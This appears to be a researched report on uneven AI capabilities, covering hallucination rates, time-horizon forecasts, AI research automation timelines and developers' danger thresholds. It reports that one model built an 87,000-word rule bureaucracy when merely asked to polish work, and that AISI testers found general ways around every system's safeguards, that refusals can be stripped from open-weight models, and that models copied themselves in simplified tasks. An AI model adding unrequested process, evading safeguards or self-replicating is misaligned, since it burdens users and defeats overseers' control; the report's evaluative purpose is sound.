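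Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls this figure the hallucination rate and defines it as follows:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Gemini 4 Carbon, a later Google model, also has a guessing rate of 4% at its medium effort setting. At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although that model ranks slightly above Carbon overall. The overall ranking hardly reflects the difference because avoiding guesses counts for only 5% of the index, according to the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October. Cutting the guessing rate from 59% to 4% would therefore raise a model's overall score by less than three points.

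The guessing rate alone can also mislead, because it leaves out the questions a system gets right. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12 answers in 100 are wrong, which means the model guesses on about 57% of the questions it can't answer. With the same knowledge and a guessing rate of 4%, it would give about one wrong answer in 100. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest guessing rates (8%), but a model can achieve that by declining most questions. A buyer needs to know the accuracy, the guessing rate, and how serious a wrong answer would be.

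Developers and outside evaluators may use the same name for different measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. Neither figure is comparable to the 51% that Artificial Analysis found for the same model.

Rankings on office work can also differ from overall rankings. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index in late October with a score of 59, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese developer, scored 46. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Kimi an Elo rating of 1678 and Carbon 1609 on a test of long business projects that end in spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Those ratings imply that Kimi would win about 60% of direct comparisons. A firm that wanted AI mainly for such projects would choose the weaker of the two for that work if it relied on the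 overall ranking.

An upgrade can also make a system worse at a particular job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher on the index than its predecessor but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it more often left out important facts. A team relying on those answers would have reason to test the new version on its own questions before switching.

### One user's tests of Fable 5.2

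Scores like these rarely show what a weakness looks like in use. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes the hard tasks he gave Claude Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November. He concluded that the model was "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

He asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with a few lit keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked on the first try.

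Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects before the bidding starts. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped the project before launch, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them something good in return. The test is therefore evidence only that Fable can plan a business.

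Fable's weaknesses were clearer when Mollick asked it for an enjoyable website based on a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors and thought the result would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate and dull, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had found none of them itself, despite using other agents as critics and fact-checkers. Mollick admits that he can't always tell whether the model lacked taste or he had failed to say what he wanted.

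新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) describes a similar problem in a larger project. Fable led a group of agents that built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days, but the quality was uneven and the themes often repeated. Mollick told it to stop adding worlds and polish the existing ones. He later found that it had set up a bureaucracy for the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules. According to the same account, Fable did better at academic research. On a first reading, its paper on entrepreneurship exceeded what Mollick would expect of a second-year doctoral student.

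Mollick concludes that the remaining unevenness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. That fits his tasks, but Fable's net score implies that someone who asks many obscure factual questions would still get 12 wrong answers in 100. He also chose the tasks himself, knew that he was judging an AI's work and had no human version to compare it with. His verdicts are most credible for the business plan and the research paper, which are in his own field. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds the demonstration convincing but says that Fable costs too much for him to test the claims.

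If Mollick's experience is typical, Fable suits work where a person with good judgement sees an early draft and can ask for changes. It is riskier when the first version goes straight to a customer.

### What records of use add

Usage figures show how widely people have adopted AI, but they are weak evidence of what it can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that nearly 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years of its general release, which is faster than personal computers or the internet spread. At that point, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects on the RLI. People were evidently finding AI useful for things other than completing whole projects on its own, such as drafting text or answering questions. Some may also have overestimated the benefit, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

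Low use is equally poor evidence that AI can't do a job. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage data a lagging indicator, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Mollick (2026) argues in *The Overhang* that models available in September 2026 could already transform large parts of the economy, but institutions adapt too slowly to keep up. Price and limited access also hold back use. Downes couldn't afford to run Fable for more than a few minutes at a time, and when Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, Google had made it available only to selected users.

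GDPval is less affected by this delay because it selected occupations by their wages and their share of digital work, whether or not their workers already used AI.

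## Forecasting when a system will be able to do a job

Testing a system on real work shows whether it can do a job now. To estimate when it will be able to do a job it still fails at, a forecaster also needs to know how far each required ability falls short and how fast that ability is improving.

Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to settle claims for storm damage. The job requires level 4 on three abilities, and the table gives invented figures for one system.

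| Ability | Level now | Growth per year | Wait until level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding policies | 5 | 1 | None |
| Planning an inquiry | 3 | 1 | 1 year |
| Judging photographs | 2 | 0.5 | 4 years |
| Average of the three | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0.8 years |

If strengths make up for weaknesses, only the average matters, and the system will be ready in about ten months. If the job is a bottleneck combination, where the weakest ability decides the result, the insurer has to wait four years. That wait falls to one year if an employee or a specialised image program judges the photographs.

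For a bottlenecked job, the rule is:

wait for an ability = (required level − current level) / growth per year

wait for the job = the longest wait for any ability that the system has to supply itself

An ability that is already high enough adds no wait. The last ability to reach its required level may not be the one that is lowest now. If planning grew by only 0.2 points a year, it would take five years to reach the required level, and planning would set the date instead of photographs. Measurement errors also shift the forecast more when growth is slow. At the original growth rates, overestimating a level by half a point makes the forecast a year too early for photographs, but only six months too early for planning.

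The rule assumes that growth is steady, that the job stays the same, and that someone has rated the job and the system on the same scale. It also depends on how the scale defines a level. On ADeLe's scales, a system that had just reached level 4 would still fail about half of the tasks at that level, so most insurers would want to wait longer before using it.

Uncertainty also tends to make the forecast date later. A forecaster might give each of three abilities the job needs an even chance of being good enough by 2028. If the abilities improve independently, the chance that all three will be good enough by then is one in eight. If one underlying ability drives them all, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, the chance is closer to one in two.

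### Time horizons in different domains

METR's work on time horizons provides measured growth rates. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempted most of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeeded. AI agents then make six attempts at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to their success rates:

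chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is a measure of difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success on tasks of about 24 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 36 seconds. If horizons doubled every four months, its successors would reach 80% on two-hour tasks about nine months later and 99% about two and a half years later. The last figure assumes that the curve keeps its shape at high success rates, which METR can't check without many more very short tasks. Still, AI systems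 could become able to do a job that tolerates many errors years before one that tolerates few, even if both consist of tasks of the same length.

Task length leaves much of a system's success or failure unexplained. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

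METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of work, mostly using published benchmark scores.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by time between failures | About 20 months |

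When two domains double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Self-driving doubles every 20 months, so a fiftyfold improvement would take more than nine years. The growth rate therefore matters more to a long-range forecast than the current gap.

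These figures are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, so METR estimated how long their tasks take people. The benchmarks also barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In some domains, length is the wrong measure. On one set of videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under 2 minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this shallow decline gives a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, which is of little use for forecasting when a system will be able to do a job.

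The growth rate that forecasters know best, that of time horizons on software tasks, has become hard to update just as systems reach tasks that take a person several days. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 14 months of progress. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where most of 2025's progress took place. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

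Even a reliable eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a day's work in any job. METR's professionals came to each task without background knowledge, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than an experienced one. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

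### A forecast with four abilities

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a model that forecasts when AI will match different groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Epoch AI's single capability index could not include these groups because no single ranking fits both human and AI results. Most people get nearly full marks on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many AI models do the opposite.

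The lab therefore gave each AI model and each group of people four abilities, a₁ to a₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a guessing score g, and four weights, w₁ to w₄, for how much each ability counts:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)))

The formula is compensatory because it adds the abilities together. The lab also tried a bottleneck version, but the calculation did not converge. That failure is weak evidence about how real tasks work, because the data were sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available and about six scores for a typical model or group.

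With so few scores, many different sets of abilities fit equally well, so the lab had to add two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. The second is that each new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, probably improves on the previous one, and by more when the gap between releases is longer. Repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of abilities without these assumptions, but with both, all ten runs produced the same four abilities, and the statistical model predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did.

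To get dates, the lab extrapolated linearly from the best models' rate of improvement over the previous year and a half. The table shows the results from six of the ten runs.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI in August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Above average adults, below experts | Matches an expert in spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
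| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every group | Already there |
| Agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Passes a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering tests | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown, since nobody had tested the newest models | None |

The other four runs fit the scores equally well but rank the people differently. They put the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities, so in these runs AI is about to pass all of them. They put people somewhat higher on fluid intelligence, so the best models are still below the average adult. The two sets of runs give the best AI models nearly the same positions but disagree about how good people are, because only a handful of measurements place people on the agentic scale. Testing more people on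 long tasks would narrow the range of forecast dates more than testing another AI model would.

Even within the six runs, the 95% intervals for the dates extend several years beyond the central estimates, and further for agentic capabilities. The straight line also depends on the scale, which has no natural unit. The forecast was already missing an important model when it was published, because GPT-6 Astra came out after the lab had finished its analysis.

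The scientific result also needs care, because every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups on this scale, and few people would say that the models of 2023 were better at science than scientists. A domain expert scored 43% on one of the chemistry tests, against 81% for the best model, mostly because the questions cover more facts than one person learns. The four abilities are those that existing benchmarks happen to separate, so an ability that no benchmark tests, such as getting better at a job over several months, can't be among them, even if lacking it is what holds a system back.

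### Why some abilities lag behind

Gaps in training data can produce strange weaknesses. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The training data consisted of a million worked solutions, each starting from a random board. The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards, but it failed on a board one move from the solution. When the puzzle was already solved, it kept moving tiles and lost. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so low confidence could not be used to detect these errors.

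Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million boards will usually include none. Every worked solution passes through such positions near its end, but almost none of the model's training puzzles started from one. Getting 1,000 of these easy starting boards by chance would take about three billion random puzzles, but a programmer could generate them directly in moments. A gap like this might persist through a lot of general scaling and then disappear after a small, targeted fix. Commercial models learn from far more varied material, and Bhatia's experiment doesn't show how many of their weaknesses have this cause.

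A second cause is that some work is easier to check than other work. Toner explains that developers can automatically reward a model for a correct answer in mathematics or a program that runs, and repeat this until the model is very good. But it may take years to learn whether a business strategy was right. Choosing a family's summer camps also has no obvious score to train on, even though it doesn't take great intellect.

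This biases forecasts, because benchmarks favour tasks that computers can check. METR expects real work to be harder than benchmarks in the same domain but doesn't know whether the difference is a fixed factor or a slower rate of improvement. Suppose a system can handle benchmark tasks eight times as long as the real tasks it can do. If both lengths double every four months, real work stays one year behind. If the length for real work doubles only every eight months, it takes two years to reach the current benchmark length, and the gap grows in the meantime.

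Some work also depends on information that nobody has written down. A colleague of Toner's who manages their research centre's finances at Georgetown University has to know how to use several awkward web portals, which instructions are out of date, and whom to call for an exception. A software project, by contrast, is already text. Toner adds that AI is harder to use where people try to trick it, as in military work, and where the job involves hands-on physical work. Her husband, a chemist, builds and rebuilds parts for his instruments, and she doubts that a system without that experience could give him good advice, even over a video call.

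AI systems also learn little on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench in July, a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI found little evidence that they improved with experience. In another of its tests, models spend up to several weeks rebuilding real computer programs from scratch, and the best model had scored 56%. Working for a long time and learning from the work are evidently different abilities. An employer can hire a person who isn't yet good enough and expect them to improve, but may have to wait for the next release to get a better AI system. One game is a narrow basis for concluding that AI systems learn little on the job, and the results predate the models of autumn 2026.

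Developers' priorities determine how long many of these gaps last. Mollick notes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that AI systems improved rapidly at mathematics once it became an obvious obstacle. He writes that many companies are working on the lack of lasting memory, but that this gap may be harder to close.

### Whether the gaps will close

In an October 2025 talk, Toner argued that AI may keep improving yet remain bad at important things. She contrasted this with two common expectations. One is that companies will soon have "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a remote employee does, so that nobody has to reorganise work around AI's weaknesses. The other is that AI will automate AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. She allows that the people who expect this may be right, and that AI could eventually surpass people at everything, but she argues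 that the order in which abilities arrive, and the years between them, will matter a great deal.

According to One Useful Thing, Tomas Pueyo thinks unevenness will stop mattering because human ability stays roughly fixed while AI's keeps growing. Even if running a vending machine is one of a system's weaker skills, the system may still become better at it than any person.

The insurance example shows how Toner and Pueyo could both be right. After four years, the system's levels are 9, 7 and 4. The gap between its best and worst abilities has grown from three levels to five, so its profile is more uneven, but it can now do the whole job. Unevenness blocks a job only while some ability is below the level the job requires. The remaining disagreement is about abilities that may hardly be improving. If judging photographs improved by 0.05 levels a year, the insurer would wait 40 years, however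 good the system became at everything else.

Mollick thinks memory could be such an ability, and he points out that some obstacles have nothing to do with AI's abilities. AI may find promising drugs ten times as fast, but trials still need patients, who take time to recruit and monitor. The growth rates in a capability profile would not show that delay.

He also describes how small the last obstacle can be. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The model did in two days what they estimated would take a person 12 years, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email other scientists for unpublished data. These limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to finish the job. A forecaster who asked when AI could produce these reviews alone would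 give a late date and miss that AI could already do nearly all of the work.

#### Reverse salients

When one weakness holds back many uses, fixing it can make them all practical at once. Mollick calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who found that a single technical or social problem often stalled the growth of electrical systems.

His example is presentation slides. By late 2025, AI models had been able to summarise a book for more than a year, but they had to write code to draw each slide, and the results were dull. Google then released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw a complete slide with legible text. When connected to a model that could do the summarising, it produced slides in almost any style. But users couldn't edit these slides, because each one was a single picture.

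The same may have been true of computer use. The paper on OSWorld, a test of computer use, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If that diagnosis was right, better clicking alone could have made many office tasks possible. METR is cautious about the diagnosis because systems also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's code directly.

The assumption of steady growth fails when a developer quickly fixes a reverse salient, the weak ability that holds a system back. If a developer raised the insurer's system from 2 to 4 on photographs within six months, the wait for the whole job would fall from four years to one, and planning would become the new bottleneck. The average over the three abilities would rise by only 0.67. Mollick advises watching bottlenecks instead of benchmarks, and expects little warning when a bottleneck is removed. An employer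 can get some warning by keeping a list of tasks that AI fails at for a known reason and retesting them after each release.

### When the job is AI research

AI research is the most important job to forecast when judging whether gaps will close, because systems that could do it might speed up progress on every other ability. The work has several parts, and forecasters disagree about which one is the bottleneck.

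The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, gave only even odds that this would happen before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

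Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Employees would have to work much more than 1.7 times as fast to have the same effect. By Amdahl's law, if half of a project's time goes into waiting for experiments to run, they would have to work almost six times as fast.

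The group used several methods to turn this evidence into a date for the AI researcher.

| Method | Projected date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in "research taste" in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

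The methods share some of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. At the low end, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2. Employees' reports can also be too optimistic, as they were in METR's first trial with programmers.

Research taste is the skill of judging which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In the group's model, AI automates coding before research taste, so taste is the later bottleneck. In the model's typical scenarios that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI has reached the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. A forecaster who doubts that will expect a later date, even if she agrees with the model about AI's coding ability.

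Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead have had trouble deciding what even the coding part of the job demands. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the time horizon he thought it required, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, although it is a judgement about the job and not a measurement of AI. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives programmers, which is closer to the job itself.

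The group's record suggests that its dates could be too early or too late. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and later raised that figure to about 75%. But if METR is right, the 1.7-fold speed-up came five months earlier than in that scenario, and in August even the most aggressive version of their model had given it less than a 4% chance.

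Google DeepMind's evidence from the previous month points to slower change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some components are becoming automated, but people remain involved. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), quotes the company as saying that AI agents write most of its production code and fix bugs, while people still review changes before they are added.

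If writing code had been the bottleneck in Google's research, progress should have sped up noticeably once agents wrote most of the code. The bottleneck was presumably something else, such as reviewing the code, choosing experiments or waiting for computing power.

Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic. In the same week as the safety report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that development was accelerating and that models had begun to help build their successors. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu called this recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps researchers design models, adjust settings, produce training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu wants human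 oversight to remain, and he did not say that the process runs without people.

His remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can help with many parts of the process before the whole becomes much faster, and the situation may have changed in six weeks. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, which Kavukcuoglu attributes partly to help from AI. But the models are variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their number is weak evidence about the pace of research. Repeating Google's October assessment would provide better evidence than either the releases or the interviews.

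METR's estimate and Google's finding could also both be accurate, since they describe different companies. Anthropic may have better systems for research, or it may have reorganised its work so that fewer steps wait for a person. The explanation matters for the forecast because other companies will get similar systems as they catch up, but whether they reorganise depends on their managers.

Faster AI research would shorten other waits by different amounts. If it doubled all the growth rates in the insurance example after one year, the system would reach the required level on photographs after 2.5 years instead of four. This assumes that the pace of research limits how fast the ability improves. If the system can improve only by seeing how thousands of repaired houses fare over several winters, the insurer will still have to wait several years.

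## Judging when a system becomes dangerous

An AI system may be able to help someone cause serious harm years before it can do a whole job by itself. The insurer in the previous section had to wait for the slowest of three abilities to develop unless an employee supplied it. A person who wants to cause harm can likewise do most of the work himself and use the system only for the part he can't do.

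The table gives invented levels for a harmful project that requires level 4 on each of three abilities.

| | Specialist knowledge | Planning | Practical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Both together | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Neither the person nor the system could complete the project alone, but together they could. The system became dangerous in this person's hands as soon as its specialist knowledge reached 4. Its average score is only 2.7 and its lowest is 0, so anyone judging it by either figure would wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

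The last row assumes that the person can use the system's knowledge as well as an expert could, which is doubtful. Even experienced consultants did worse on one task when GPT-4 misled them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes people without a scientific background who used AI to plan a virology procedure. Their odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times those of people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate this implies depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group succeeded, about 34% would succeed with AI, but if 2% did, about 9% would. Writing a plan is also easier than carrying it out, though AISI reports that novices with AI succeeded at some hard laboratory tasks too.

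Attackers can also tolerate more failure than employers can. Suppose a system succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task. No employer would rely on it, but an attacker who can try 60 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), if the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts help an attacker only when each failure takes little time or money and goes unnoticed, so they matter more for attacks on computers than for laboratory work, where a failed attempt can take weeks.

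### Thresholds for separate domains

Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in one domain at which they require extra safeguards, even if the system isn't generally capable. Morris and colleagues note that the leading companies' safety frameworks concentrate on detecting spikes, and recommend tracking the floor as well because they expect dangerous spikes to emerge more easily from a higher floor.

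OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as the company revised it in April 2025, has two thresholds in each of three domains. In condensed form, they are:

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps experts create a dangerous new kind of threat, or completes the process without people |
| Cyber operations | Removes existing obstacles to carrying out attacks at scale | Attacks well-defended systems without human help |
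| AI research | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

A system at High needs safeguards before release, and a system at Critical needs them during development as well.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for the same three domains and for harmful manipulation. For AI research, it distinguishes substantially accelerating progress from fully automating a research team's work.

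Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates the thresholds for automated AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also assesses known weapons and misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions). This scheme has no separate category for cyber operations, although Anthropic tests its models' cyber abilities before release and adds safeguards against misuse. A system could therefore cross a cyber threshold at OpenAI but have no equivalent threshold at Anthropic.

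The next table lists the main dates on which developers reached a threshold, or acted as if they had.

| Date | Developer and system | Domain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology and chemistry | Stricter safeguards as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber operations | Treated as High |
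| July 2026 | Anthropic, its best models at the time | AI research | Possibly past the early-warning threshold |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber operations | Critical |

The July 2026 entry is METR's judgement, from its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In October, Google found that AI had not significantly accelerated its research, which suggests that its own models had not crossed the threshold.

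X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development on 7 August after internal tests found significant progress in cybersecurity and agentic coding. *AI #181*, by thezvi, noted that Astra was still on track for a wide release, and OpenAI released it in September. Crossing the framework's highest threshold thus changed how OpenAI developed the model but didn't prevent its public release.

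AI companies first treated their systems as dangerous in biology, then in cyber operations, and then perhaps in AI research. This order fits the idea that a system can help people do harm before it can do harm alone. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) likewise noted that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly to address misuse by people. But the order reflects company decisions, and companies set some thresholds lower than others. A precautionary decision means only that the company couldn't rule out the dangerous ability.

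### What the UK institute measured

AISI applied its own tests to more than 30 leading systems, which makes its results easier to compare over time than companies' announcements. The December 2025 report covers models released from 2022 to October 2025.

| Domain | Test | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Biology | More than 280 open-ended questions, on which experts scored 38% | 40% below the experts (2022) | 60% above the experts |
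| Laboratory troubleshooting | Questions about experiments that go wrong, on which experts scored 44% | Below the experts (until mid-2024) | Almost 90% above the experts |
| Software | Tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Copying itself to other computers | 11 simplified tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

The biology and troubleshooting results are relative to the experts' scores, so the best model, at 60% above the experts' 38%, scored about 61%. Experts in these comparisons usually had a PhD in a relevant subject.

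By these measures, biology knowledge became a spike well before cyber ability did. The comparison is loose, because the biology test asks for answers and the cyber test requires carrying out a task. AISI also tested systems on longer projects, where they did much worse. In a simulated computer network with nine stages, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the other two. In a genetic design task, they could find the parts but often failed to put them together in the right order. They were better at the early steps of copying themselves, such as obtaining computing power, than at the later ones.

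A system with this profile can give good advice at many points but needs a person to connect the steps. In 2025, such a system was therefore more worrying as an assistant to a capable person than as an independent attacker.

The length of cyber tasks that systems could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. AISI estimates that this length doubled about every eight months, and treats eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. At that rate, a length of one hour in mid-2025 would have grown to almost five hours by the end of 2026. OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical suggests that progress was faster, so AISI's figures are better evidence of the order in which abilities arrived than of current levels.

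### Whether a weakness makes a system safe

A developer whose system still fails at long projects might argue that this failure makes it safe. The argument needs several premises:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability.
2. Tests show that the system lacks this ability.
3. No person or tool will supply it.
4. The system will go on lacking it for as long as anyone relies on the argument.

If all four are true, the system can't cause the harm. But each can fail.

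The claim that a harm requires a particular ability assumes that the ability is a bottleneck, meaning that other strengths can't make up for weakness in it. If they can, a system that plans badly might still succeed by trying many plans. The developer therefore needs evidence about what the harmful task requires as well as about what the system can do.

#### People and tools

Misuse is the clearest case of a person supplying an ability that the system lacks. A system's weakness protects against misuse only if the people who want to misuse it share that weakness. For example, a novice in a laboratory may not be able to interpret what he sees. Until recently, systems were far worse than PhD students at giving advice about photographs of experiments, so they could not help him much. In mid-2025, UK AISI found the first models that gave better advice than experts.

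Developers can instead try to stop the system from helping, by training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what it produces. AISI's testers found a general way around these safeguards in every system they examined, but the expert time required rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading systems released six months apart. That improvement came from investment in safeguards, not general ability. Across the models in one competition, a standard measure of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so a buyer or regulator can't infer from a strong capability profile that a model is hard to misuse.

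Safeguards also last only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and cheaply remove its refusals. AISI cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. An ability that appears in a closed model could therefore be available without safeguards within a year, unless it depends on something open developers can't copy.

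Better tools can also fill gaps in a model's abilities. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and other software around one leading model, and its success on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing an unimproved version needed. On a public test of software engineering, the newest models with basic software did not match the previous generation's best agents. Testing a model with basic software can therefore understate what a determined user will get from it.

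#### The next model

The weakness may also disappear in the next release. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. It still misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

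Three months later, METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The argument from weakness therefore still held in this domain after the new release, although engineering skills had improved.

#### What tests can miss

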